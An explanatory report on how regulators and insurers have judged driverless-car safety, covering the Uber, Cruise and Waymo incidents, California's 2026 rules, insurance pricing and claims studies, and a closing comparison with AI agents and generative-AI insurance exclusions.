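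Uber was therefore relying on the safety driver, who was watching a television programme on her phone. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down at it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash but also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of staff in each car from two to one. Its managers could review video of the drivers but rarely did. The company had no safety division or formal safety plan.

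Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, long before investigators published their findings. He cited police video of the collision, which was enough to justify stopping the cars but not to identify what was wrong with the company. Arizona had never asked how Uber kept its drivers attentive, and the NTSB listed the state's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive drivers.

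Test mileage would not have exposed this weakness. Uber's cars had driven a long way in automated mode, and each uneventful mile probably made it easier for a driver to stop watching.

### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was programmed to do. It drove about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

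Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise staff met officials from several agencies the next day. According to the California DMV, Cruise staff showed it video that ended at the car's first stop, and nobody mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video at the meeting.

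Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. Cruise staff had planned to play the full video and let officials draw their own conclusions, but poor internet connections interrupted it in some of the meetings, and they never described the dragging aloud. The firm found no evidence that staff had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

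A bad connection cannot explain everything. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

On 24 October 2023, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The DMV said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations in other states.

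| Date | Action | Fault it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | DMV suspended both driverless permits | Driving and disclosure |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision | Driving |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved a $112,500 penalty | Disclosure |
| September 2024 | NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and extra reporting duties | Disclosure |
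| November 2024 | Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine | Disclosure |

In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market. The DMV's suspension had kept Cruise from offering driverless service in California for more than a year, but it does not fully explain GM's decision.

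### Which of Cruise's faults mattered more?

Cruise's fines, about $2.1 million in total, were all for the incomplete disclosure. The company addressed the driving error with a software update about five weeks after the crash. The agencies could enforce clear legal duties on reporting but had no comparable rule on how a car should behave after hitting someone, so the fines don't necessarily mean that the disclosure was the more serious fault.

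By 3 October, the DMV knew that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian, and it let the service continue. It suspended the permits 11 days after it received the full video. But that video revealed both the dragging and Cruise's failure to mention it, so the dates alone can't show which led to the suspension.

In August 2023, a week after the CPUC allowed paid rides throughout San Francisco, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. There was no accusation of concealment in that case, and the DMV didn't suspend Cruise as it did after the October crash. This is only weak evidence that the alleged concealment led to the suspension, because the October crash was also much worse. The DMV might have suspended Cruise even if it had disclosed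 everything.

Regulators have good reason to treat incomplete disclosure as a wider fault than a driving error, because the DMV gets most of its information about any fleet from the company that runs it. A driving error is evidence about one part of the software, and engineers can test whether they have fixed it. But if a company leaves the worst part of a crash out of its report, officials have to question its other reports too, including any evidence that the fix works.

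### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped bus. Austin's school district then reported about 20 violations since the start of the school year, at least five of them after Waymo had told the district about a software fix. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when children were arriving and leaving, but Waymo refused.

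Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars for a software update in December. It said its cars had far fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but accepted that their behaviour around buses should be better. A low injury rate is weak evidence that the cars obey the rule against passing stopped buses, because a car can pass many of them before a child steps out.

The Austin district kept reporting violations after the recall, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation. The same month, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph. It used a model of an attentive human driver to estimate that a person would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA also opened an investigation into that crash.

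Waymo kept operating throughout. Texas had no state authorization to suspend, because companies did not need one until May 2026. California's DMV expanded Waymo's permitted area on 21 November 2025, during the federal investigation. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, the company had previously been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north and mainly to the city of Los Angeles in the south.

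### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Around 5 p.m., requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of it the next day.

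A CPUC judge asked Waymo for an explanation. Waymo (2026) replied that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a stoppage, which is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the other 60 or so, someone had to retrieve it. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand.

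Waymo argued that the total overstated its effect on traffic because it included cars stuck in ordinary congestion and cars that may not have needed help. That is plausible, but the company did not report how long each stop lasted or how many of the cars had passengers, although the judge had asked about both. It had claimed at a hearing three weeks earlier that the stoppage data were confidential. It released the total voluntarily and reserved the right to keep similar figures secret in future.

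Waymo told the CPUC that it had added an alert for surges in requests and a way to mark a blacked-out area so that the cars ask for less help. The company saw no safety issue that the CPUC's new rules needed to address.

City officials disagreed about the risk. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) pointed out that emergency crews had moved many stalled cars using the steering wheel and pedals. Crews could not do this with vehicles that lack those controls, and an earthquake could strand a whole fleet of such vehicles. The agency wanted regulators to consider how well a company could cope if its entire fleet failed.

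The CPUC left Waymo's permit in place, and its staff approved a larger service area in August (CPUC, 2026). Waymo had supplied a cause, a count and a remedy, and nobody is known to have been seriously hurt. Cruise's case differed on both disclosure and harm, so the comparison cannot show whether Waymo kept its permit because of its disclosure or because there were no known serious injuries.

### Immobilisation reports

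Since its 2026 rules took effect, the California DMV has required companies with deployed driverless cars to file quarterly reports of every "vehicle immobilization". Operators of commercial fleets must identify the car and give the time and place of each one. They also report their mileage quarterly, so officials can calculate immobilizations per mile. City officials could not do this in 2023, when they had hundreds of complaints but no mileage data.

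A rate would still be a poor measure of what happens during a power cut. Suppose a fleet has 30 immobilisations in an ordinary week and 1,500 in one evening. The average over the quarter would be about 145 a week, which might suggest a general fault in the cars. The times and locations would show that nearly 80 per cent of the quarter's immobilisations happened on one evening, and that the company needed more remote staff or cars that required less help.

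The reports can also arrive too late to be useful in an emergency. If a power outage strands cars on 2 January, the company does not have to report it until 31 March.

### What California's 2026 rules added

California's DMV can now ask a company for information without waiting for its next report. The DMV's rules let it send a "preliminary information notice" about a specific incident, with a short deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard. It can also send a fuller request for information. Either can follow a complaint from a public agency or a member of the public, and a preliminary notice can also be based on a credible video posted online. The company must supply everything the DMV asks for, which may include footage, the software version and a list of all similar incidents. If the company does not respond, the DMV can suspend its permit after 30 days' notice.

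On 3 October, the DMV could have demanded in writing that Cruise hand over all the footage, instead of relying on what the company chose to play at a meeting. That would have made Cruise's omission harder to excuse.

*Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that police in San Bruno stopped a driverless car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025 and had nobody to ticket. Police can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Since July 2026, a company that receives a notice has had to send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believed the car had put someone at risk. The rule sets no fine. Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of the UL 4600 safety standard, told Rodriguez that a few hundred dollars would mean little to a large company anyway, and that what matters is what the citations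 lead to.

The California DMV can also restrict a permit without suspending it. It can limit the number of cars, their speed, and the areas, types of road, hours and weather in which they drive, or require a person aboard. It normally gives 30 days' notice but can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can ask for a hearing, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. If the restriction was immediate, the hearing must take place within 21 days of the request.

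The DMV can still act immediately against a company for misrepresenting safety information alone. It could therefore suspend a company for hiding a crash without having to prove that its cars are dangerous.

### The freeway ban

The best-known use of the new powers came in November 2026. Waymo had begun freeway trips in Los Angeles a year earlier. In May 2026, it paused freeway rides nationwide after its cars drove into construction zones. NHTSA cited 13 such cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May alone, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Waymo recalled thousands of cars in June, updated its software, and returned to the freeways in late July.

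On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame where construction crews were working. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. Potter gives these dates in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* and notes that video of the second incident spread widely online.

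The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November but did not announce this until the 17th. It found an imminent hazard because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV said the latest incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after similar incidents on 18 May. It is unclear whether the DMV had ordered those restrictions or Waymo had adopted them itself.

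Waymo stressed that nobody had been hurt and the cars had not hit anything. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets but kept providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

This is the clearest case of California acting solely because of how the cars drove, since the DMV did not accuse Waymo of hiding anything. The state acted even though Waymo's latest figures show 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. Those figures cover all of Waymo's driverless miles, most of them on ordinary streets, and contain almost no information about how often a car stays out of a closed lane.

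### Why a narrower decision needs different evidence

A regulator that can only suspend a whole service or leave it alone needs strong evidence before it acts. Suppose officials suspect a fault that matters only on freeways, and expect it to do $4 million of harm a month if it is real. Suspending the whole service would cost passengers and the company $10 million a month, while a freeway ban would cost them $1 million. Full suspension would do more harm than good even if the officials were certain of the fault. The ban would be worthwhile if they thought the fault was at least 25 per cent likely to be real.

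On that basis, two incidents in two days can justify a ban, though they are far too few to give a reliable crash rate. The DMV can also act before anyone is injured, which Arizona did not do in 2018.

The evidence for lifting a restriction is narrower too. MyNewsLA reports that Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. For construction zones, the number of closures the cars meet is a better measure of exposure than total mileage, because most freeway miles have no construction. If the cars met 1,000 closures in testing and entered none, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent. But at that rate, a fleet that met 200 closures a day could still drive into about 18 a month. The California DMV's rule requires the company to submit data describing how it has dealt with the problem,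 but sets no maximum failure rate. The DMV decides whether it is satisfied.

Waymo can collect some of this evidence because, according to Potter, it still tests on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. When a car heads for a closed lane, the person at the wheel will presumably take over, and the DMV needs to know about those takeovers. Waymo might not have to report them now that disengagement reports have ended, so the DMV would have to ask about them specifically.

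Graded restrictions, such as keeping cars off freeways or out of heavy rain, work best when officials can tell where a fault will appear. Cruise's software could have misclassified a collision on any street, and a smaller fleet would have made that less frequent without making any single car safer. Limiting roads or hours is even less useful against a company that omits facts from its reports, because the DMV would rely on those reports to decide when to lift the limit.

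## What did insurers rely on when they covered driverless vehicles?

Insurers had almost no claims data when they first covered driverless cars. According to a broker who arranges this cover, they charged as much as they could and asked where the cars would drive, who would be aboard and how the company had tested them. Waymo has since built up a record of very few claims, but whether that record changed any premium is not public. The clearest public example of driving data changing a price is a 2026 discount for Tesla owners, whose cars still need a human to supervise them.

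### How insurers price a fleet

An insurer calculates the expected cost of claims by multiplying the number of claims it expects per mile (the frequency) by their average cost (the severity) and by the miles the fleet will drive. It then adds loadings to cover its expenses, its profit and the chance that its estimate is wrong.

Suppose a fleet of human-driven taxis covers 10 million miles a year. The insurer expects 30 property damage claims averaging $10,000 each and 10 injury claims averaging $100,000 each. The expected cost of claims is $1.3 million, or 13 cents a mile. If loadings make up 35 per cent of the premium, the fleet pays $2 million, or 20 cents a mile. The insurer most needs to know about injury claims, because they are a quarter of all claims but more than three-quarters of the cost.

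A premium depends on more than how safely the fleet drives. In Car Curious' podcast interview *How To Insure Autonomous Vehicles w/Steve Miller of Hub International*, the broker Steve Miller says cover costs more in the American Southeast, and most of all in Louisiana, because people there sue more often. Miller also warns about some managing general agents, firms that write policies on an insurer's behalf. Investors may push them to put growth first, which can lead them to charge too little. A cheap policy is therefore weak evidence that an insurer has examined a fleet and found it safe.

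### Covering a fleet with no history

An underwriter with no claims to work from can charge more. Miller told Car Curious that early insurers of automated cars, who had to file their rates with each state, added the highest surcharge they could.

The underwriter can also take on less of the risk. A limit caps what the insurer will pay, and a deductible or retention makes the insured company pay the first part of each loss. Operators of large fleets often buy cover in layers from several insurers, called a tower. Suppose a developer keeps the first $1 million of any claim, one insurer covers the next $9 million, and a second covers the $40 million above that. If an injury claim settles for $12 million, the developer pays $1 million, the first insurer $9 million and the second $2 million.

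In this arrangement the developer pays for nearly all the minor collisions, which are frequent enough to estimate from a few million miles. The insurers cover the rare, severe claims, for which the same miles provide very little evidence. According to Miller, towers for driverless fleets can reach tens of millions of dollars. Their height depends on fleet size, the operational design domain (ODD) and how many passengers each vehicle carries. The developer's share depends on its balance sheet.

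Exclusions remove particular losses from a policy, sometimes by accident. Buchanan and Myers (2023), two lawyers at Covington, cite a standard American policy for private cars that excludes equipment that receives or transmits data signals unless it is permanently installed. Insurers wrote this wording with car stereos in mind, but a court might have to decide whether it applies to a self-driving kit that the owner can remove. Extra cover for electronics might not help either, because it excludes equipment essential to the car's normal operation.

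A developer can also set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. The captive collects premiums, sets money aside for claims, and keeps the profit if claims are low. Miller thinks this makes sense once a fleet is large and well funded. The developer probably understands its own cars better than any outside underwriter. But unless the captive buys cover from another insurer, no outside insurer stands to lose money if the developer has misjudged the risk.

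Finally, the developer can keep the risk itself. Tesla has told investors in its annual reports that it self-insures against product liability claims involving its vehicles, so it would probably pay them from its own funds. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver assistance system. That case involved a human driver, and Car Curious noted that no driverless car had yet led to a verdict of that kind. But an underwriter pricing the highest layer of a developer's liability coverage still has to consider the possibility.

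### What underwriters asked for

Miller traces this line of work to Drive.ai, a start-up that held California's seventh permit for testing automated cars. Miller says that the first six holders were large manufacturers and that Drive.ai was the first company that had to find insurance to meet the state's requirement.

Miller initially argued to insurers that a test car with a trained person at the wheel and an engineer in the passenger seat should be at least as safe as an ordinary car. An underwriter who accepted this could start from human drivers' insurance claims. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe later showed the weakness of that assumption, because the safety driver was looking at her phone.

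Underwriters wanted to know how many vehicles a company had, where and when they would drive, whether a safety driver would be aboard and whether they would carry passengers. They also questioned the company's staff on conference calls. Miller says that insurers wanted to see a company progress from simulation to a closed course, then to roads with a safety driver, and finally to roads with no one in the driver's seat. Some developers also paid outside firms to validate parts of their programme, such as safety-driver training.

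This list, which includes the safety case, resembles what California asks for in a permit application. Miller described combining simulated data, road data and the work of safety case specialists into something actuaries, who calculate insurers' risks, could use. He did not explain how much weight each part carried. Actuaries normally want hundreds of millions or billions of miles before they consider a record credible, so most early decisions must have depended heavily on judgement.

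This account comes from one broker, who is paid to present developers to insurers and so has reason to stress the value of openness. It is still more informative than most predictions about the market. For example, Gemma Ros of the insurance comparison site The Zebra wrote in PropertyCasualty360 in December 2025 that insurers would have to consider software versions and how often drivers use automation. She expected some insurers to stay out of the market until they had better actuarial data.

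Even less is public about driverless trucks, and no truck developer is known to have published a study of its insurance claims. A low claim rate for robotaxis would help insurers only a little in pricing coverage for trucks, because a loaded truck travels faster and does far more damage when it hits something. If trucks had half as many injury claims per mile as robotaxis but each claim cost four times as much, their injury claims would cost insurers twice as much per mile.

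### What proof of insurance shows

California requires companies testing self-driving cars to prove they can pay $5 million for harm, but this proof doesn't show that the cars are safe. The DMV bars companies from running test cars on public roads whenever their proof is not in effect. It requires the same amount from a company with ten cars as from one with a thousand.

How an injured person gets paid depends on which of the three permitted forms of proof the manufacturer uses. With an insurance policy, the insurer handles the claim and often settles it without a trial. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a surety bond for deployed cars pays only if the manufacturer fails to pay a final judgment, so the injured person may first have to win in court. With self-insurance, the injured person relies on the company itself to pay.

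A company that deploys cars needs this proof in addition to the proof it gave for testing, and each vehicle's owner must still meet the state's ordinary insurance requirement. The March 2024 text of the California DMV's *Instrument of Insurance* allowed the policy for testing to come from a surplus lines insurer. These insurers are not licensed in the state in the usual way but may cover unusual risks that licensed insurers decline, so they are a natural choice for a new technology.

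A rich company with dangerous cars could easily meet the $5 million requirement, while a careful start-up with little money might not. A start-up that cannot self-insure or get a bond is not allowed to test unless an underwriter agrees to insure it.

Other states require very different amounts. *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith, 2026), a survey for Connecticut's legislature, found that 38 states had laws on liability cover for automated vehicles. Half of these states required only the same cover as for ordinary cars, and no state set a minimum above $10 million.

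| State | Minimum liability cover |
|---|---|
| Arizona | $25,000 for one injured person, $50,000 for all those injured in a crash, $15,000 for property |
| Alabama | $100,000 for private vehicles, $1 million for those run by a business, $2 million for automated commercial motor vehicles |
| Florida | $1 million for vehicles in an on-demand network |
| Louisiana | $2 million for commercial vehicles without a conventional driver |
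| California | $5 million |
| Massachusetts, for testing | Ordinary cover plus several other policies, including $10 million of umbrella cover |

These differences are unrelated to how the cars drive. For the same robotaxi, Arizona's minimum injury cover per person is one two-hundredth of the total cover California requires. A serious spinal injury can cost millions of dollars, so in a state with a low minimum the victim depends on the company having bought more cover than required or having enough money of its own.

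### The two Swiss Re studies

The best public evidence from insurance comes from two studies by Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). The studies compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. If a human driver runs into the back of a stationary Waymo car, the claim normally goes to that driver's insurer and does not count against Waymo. Liability claims therefore reflect fault more closely than the police-reported and federal crash data that other studies used.

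Swiss Re based its human baseline on claims against private cars insured in the same postcodes as Waymo's service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* explains that Swiss Re estimated claim rates from the annual mileage of the insured drivers in those areas. Waymo published the first results in 2023 and the second in *New Swiss Re study* (2024).

| | 2023 study | 2024 study |
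|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 3.8 million | 25.3 million |
| Cities | San Francisco, Phoenix | San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin |
| Property damage claims against Waymo | 3 | 9 |
| Property damage claims expected from human drivers | 12 | 78 |
| Injury claims against Waymo | 0 | 2 |
| Injury claims expected from human drivers | 4 | 26 |
| Data behind the human baseline | Over 600,000 claims, 125 billion miles | Over 500,000 claims, 200 billion miles |

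Waymo announced in 2023 that its cars had "completely eliminated" injury claims. That was too strong a conclusion from 3.8 million miles. At the human rate of 1.11 injury claims per million miles, human drivers would have had about 4.2 claims over that distance, with a 1.5 per cent chance of none. The cars were probably safer, but by the rule of three the data were consistent with a reduction as small as 29 per cent.

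The second study is much stronger. It found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Waymo had nine property damage claims, against 78 expected. If claims arrive independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95 per cent interval for the true average is 4.1 to 17.1 claims. This gives a 95 per cent interval of 78 to 95 per cent for the reduction in property damage claims.

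The same calculation for two injury claims gives an interval from 0.24 to 7.2. Compared with the 26 claims expected, that is a reduction of 72 to 99 per cent. Both reductions are far too large to be luck, even though the injury figure depends on only two claims.

Swiss Re also compared Waymo with newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, that had features such as automatic emergency braking. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86 per cent for property damage and 90 per cent for injury. This answers the objection that Waymo was only safer than older cars, although the newer cars still had ordinary drivers.

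Both injury claims were still open when Waymo published the results in December 2024. They might have closed without any payment, which would improve the record. But more claims might also have arrived, since NBC Bay Area reported that the data ran to the end of July 2024, and people injured in California generally have two years to sue. With three more injury claims, the reduction would have been 81 per cent, with an interval from 55 to 94 per cent. Late claims could have made the advantage smaller, but it would take many of them to remove it.

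The human baseline is so large that chance hardly affects it, but it may not be the right comparison. Swiss Re grouped drivers by where they live, but people also drive elsewhere. Someone who lives in central San Francisco may commute on a freeway, where claims per mile are usually lower than on city streets. Waymo's cars stayed mostly on city streets, so the comparison probably made them look worse relative to human drivers.

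The comparison may also have favoured Waymo because its cars record every crash from several angles, which makes it hard for anyone to exaggerate or invent a claim. Miller expects such recordings to remove many of the disputes that make insurance expensive. If so, part of the reduction in claims came from better crash evidence rather than better driving. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that claims were "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay some of them for reasons other than responsibility.

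Employees of Waymo and Swiss Re wrote the studies. Waymo supplied the claims and mileage data for its own cars. Swiss Re had worked with Waymo since 2022 and may want business from the driverless car industry. But Swiss Re loses money if it misjudges risks, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), using different data, later found a large reduction in crashes.

The studies contain no premiums, deductibles or limits, and they don't establish that Swiss Re or anyone else offered Waymo better terms because of the results. The president of Apollo ibott, which underwrites insurance in the Lloyd's market in London, praised the 2024 study in Waymo's announcement, but that doesn't show what any policy cost.

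No larger claims study seems to have followed the 2024 study. A June 2026 paper on insurance pricing still cited it for claims figures. By that month, Waymo's cars had driven about 270 million miles without a driver, so the published claims record covers less than a tenth of those miles.

### From a claims record to a price

The earlier example of a fleet driving 10 million miles a year used claim rates close to Swiss Re's baseline for human drivers. If we keep its invented claim costs and loadings and change only the number of claims to match the 2024 results, the premium falls sharply.

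| Claim rates used | Expected cost of claims | Premium | Premium per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | $1.3 million | $2 million | 20 cents |
| Waymo in the 2024 study | $115,000 | $176,000 | 1.8 cents |
| Top of both intervals for Waymo | $353,000 | $543,000 | 5.4 cents |

A cautious underwriter would charge three times as much as one who took Waymo's record at face value, but about a quarter of the price for human drivers. The cost of the worst claim is a bigger uncertainty. A single $10 million injury claim would use up 57 years of premiums at the lowest price. An insurer might therefore accept that the cars rarely crash and still charge well above 1.8 cents.

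When a fleet has only a short record, the standard actuarial method is to take a weighted average of its own claim rate and the rate of a wider group. The fleet's own rate gets a weight of Z = w/(w + K), where w is its mileage and K is the mileage at which the two rates count equally. K is larger when claims vary a lot by chance, and smaller when the group's members differ more in their underlying risk.

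Jang (2026) applied this method to Waymo in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Because detailed claims were not public, Jang used federal reports of 648 crashes over an estimated 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026. The four cities together had 5.59 reported crashes per million miles.

| City | Miles (millions) | Own crash rate per million miles | Weight on own rate | Blended rate |
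|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 46% | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 39% | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 32% | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 12% | 6.12 |

These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles. Even in Phoenix, where Waymo had driven nearly 47 million miles in the period, the four-city average gets more weight than the local record. Austin has the worst rate, but its record is so short that its blended rate is close to the four-city average. Many of the crashes were minor, so the rates illustrate the method but should not be read as claim rates.

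A new city has no record of its own, so Jang's model relies most on records from existing cities that resemble it in features such as street layout, junctions and how many people walk. For instance, it treats Boston as similar to San Francisco, and Denver as similar to Austin and Phoenix.

This idea is sensible but not yet ready to be used for setting prices. When Jang left out one city at a time and predicted its crashes from the other three, the models that used similarity did no better than a simpler one that treated all cities as equally relevant. Simulations suggested that a test would need about twelve cities to have a good chance of detecting a benefit.

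The forecasts for new cities also look too low. Jang predicts 1.18 reported crashes per million miles in Boston, about a fifth of the average in the four existing cities. In the model, the software version that most of the cars were running accounts for much of the existing crash rate, and the forecasts appear to omit that effect. The range around the Boston figure is wide, from 0.14 to 8.3, which reflects how little could be known before any cars drove there.

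Software updates make old claims and old test miles less informative. An insurer may set a price for a year, but the fleet's software could change several times in that period, and an injury claim may not settle until the version involved has been retired. The insurer could ask for notice of major releases and reserve the right to change its terms.

### A discount for assisted driving

In January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge about half as much per mile when a Tesla was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is a driver-assistance system despite its name.

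Suppose a Tesla owner drives 1,000 miles a month at a normal rate of 8 cents a mile. If the system is on for 600 of those miles, the owner pays 4 cents a mile for them, and the monthly charge falls from $80 to $56.

Lemonade said it would use data from the car to tell assisted miles from manual ones, and that Teslas using the system had far fewer accidents. It does not appear to have published the claims and mileage data behind the 50 per cent figure. In the interview, Miller described a 50 per cent credit for Tesla drivers, probably this one, as "aspirational". He meant that the insurer believed the cars were safer but had not derived the discount from past losses.

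Comparing crash rates for assisted and manual miles can easily mislead. If people mostly turn the system on for freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile, the system will look safer even if it makes no difference. Drivers may also take over when the road gets difficult, and the insurer then has to decide whether to count a crash three seconds later as assisted or manual.

The discount could still make business sense. An insurer needs to predict which miles will cost less, but does not need to know why. If freeway miles are cheap to insure, half price for assisted miles may be accurate even if the software does nothing to lower the cost. The insurer would then have to charge more for manual miles, since a larger share of them would be city driving. A regulator, however, needs to know whether the software itself reduces crashes.

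The discount is therefore evidence that driving data changed a price, but it is weak evidence about driverless cars, since the claim rate might be low only because attentive owners catch the software's mistakes.

### Who pays first

An insurer that covers a driverless car also has to know whether it can recover a payout from anyone else. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018), a survey of national policies, describes the United Kingdom as the only country that had changed its liability law for such cases.

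The main benefit is that victims can be paid sooner. They must show that the car caused the accident, but not that its software was defective, which could take years and require expert witnesses. The insurer, which has more money and experience, deals with the question of a defect afterwards. The Act also protects the person in the driver's seat, who can claim if hurt while the car was driving itself. Ordinary liability cover does not pay drivers for injuries they cause to themselves. The policy may exclude accidents caused by software changes that it prohibits, or by the owner's failure to install an update that the owner should have known was critical to safety.

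American insurers have argued for something similar without a special law. According to Buchanan and Myers, the insurer Travelers wants motor insurance to pay first, because a product liability lawsuit over a dented bumper would cost more than the repair. Insurers would then pursue manufacturers over defects, which would give manufacturers a reason to build safer cars. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin would go further. They would charge manufacturers a federal fee, eventually based on how often their vehicles crash, and use it to reimburse insurers. The fee would put a public price on each company's safety record. Buchanan and Myers thought such schemes were unlikely to become law soon.

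Manufacturers can also sell the insurance themselves, as Tesla began doing in 2019. The same company then makes the car and pays the claim, so there is no second lawsuit to recover the money from the manufacturer. But this also means that no outside insurer has a financial reason to look for a defect.

To recover money from a manufacturer, an insurer needs evidence about the crash, which the manufacturer usually holds. Suppose a car is driving itself at 50 mph, hands control back to the person inside, and hits a lorry two seconds later. The insurer needs to know exactly when the handover happened, what warning the person received and what the car had detected. The insurer may be able to recover its costs if the system was at fault, but not if the person was. In that case, the person may also have no claim for their own injuries.

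British insurers therefore pressed for access to vehicle data while the rules were still being written. In 2022, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, recommended requiring companies that hold this data to share it with insurers who need it to settle a claim. They also recommended that companies keep it for 39 months, slightly longer than the three years people usually have to sue over an injury. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 left the details of data sharing to later regulations. Until those are in force, an insurer may have to pay a claim before it knows whether the manufacturer will give it the evidence it needs to get its money back.

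## What are AI agents asked to prove, and how far does the comparison hold?

A business can deploy an AI agent with much less evidence than California demands for a robotaxi. State laws require the developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to get a permit for each use of a model. Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A few specialist insurers cover it, sometimes after testing the agent themselves.

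Some methods used for driverless cars, such as approving a system only for stated conditions, would suit AI agents. The statistics apply less well, because one flaw in a popular model can affect thousands of customers at once.

### Exclusions from ordinary policies

Businesses commonly buy general liability insurance, which pays if they injure someone, damage property or defame a competitor. Many American insurers base these policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

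| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Each form excludes coverage for losses "arising out of" generative AI. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. Most current agents run on language models, so they presumably qualify. It is harder to say how closely the AI must be connected to the loss. If an agent orders the wrong machine part and the machine later injures a worker, the insurer could blame the agent's order, while the business could blame its own failure to inspect the part.

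These exclusions matter less for a mistaken payment, because general liability policies rarely cover purely financial losses. A business would be more likely to claim under errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for those policies and for directors' liability cover. The law firm Jones Day (2026) quotes its definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions, and so would include a spam filter if read literally.

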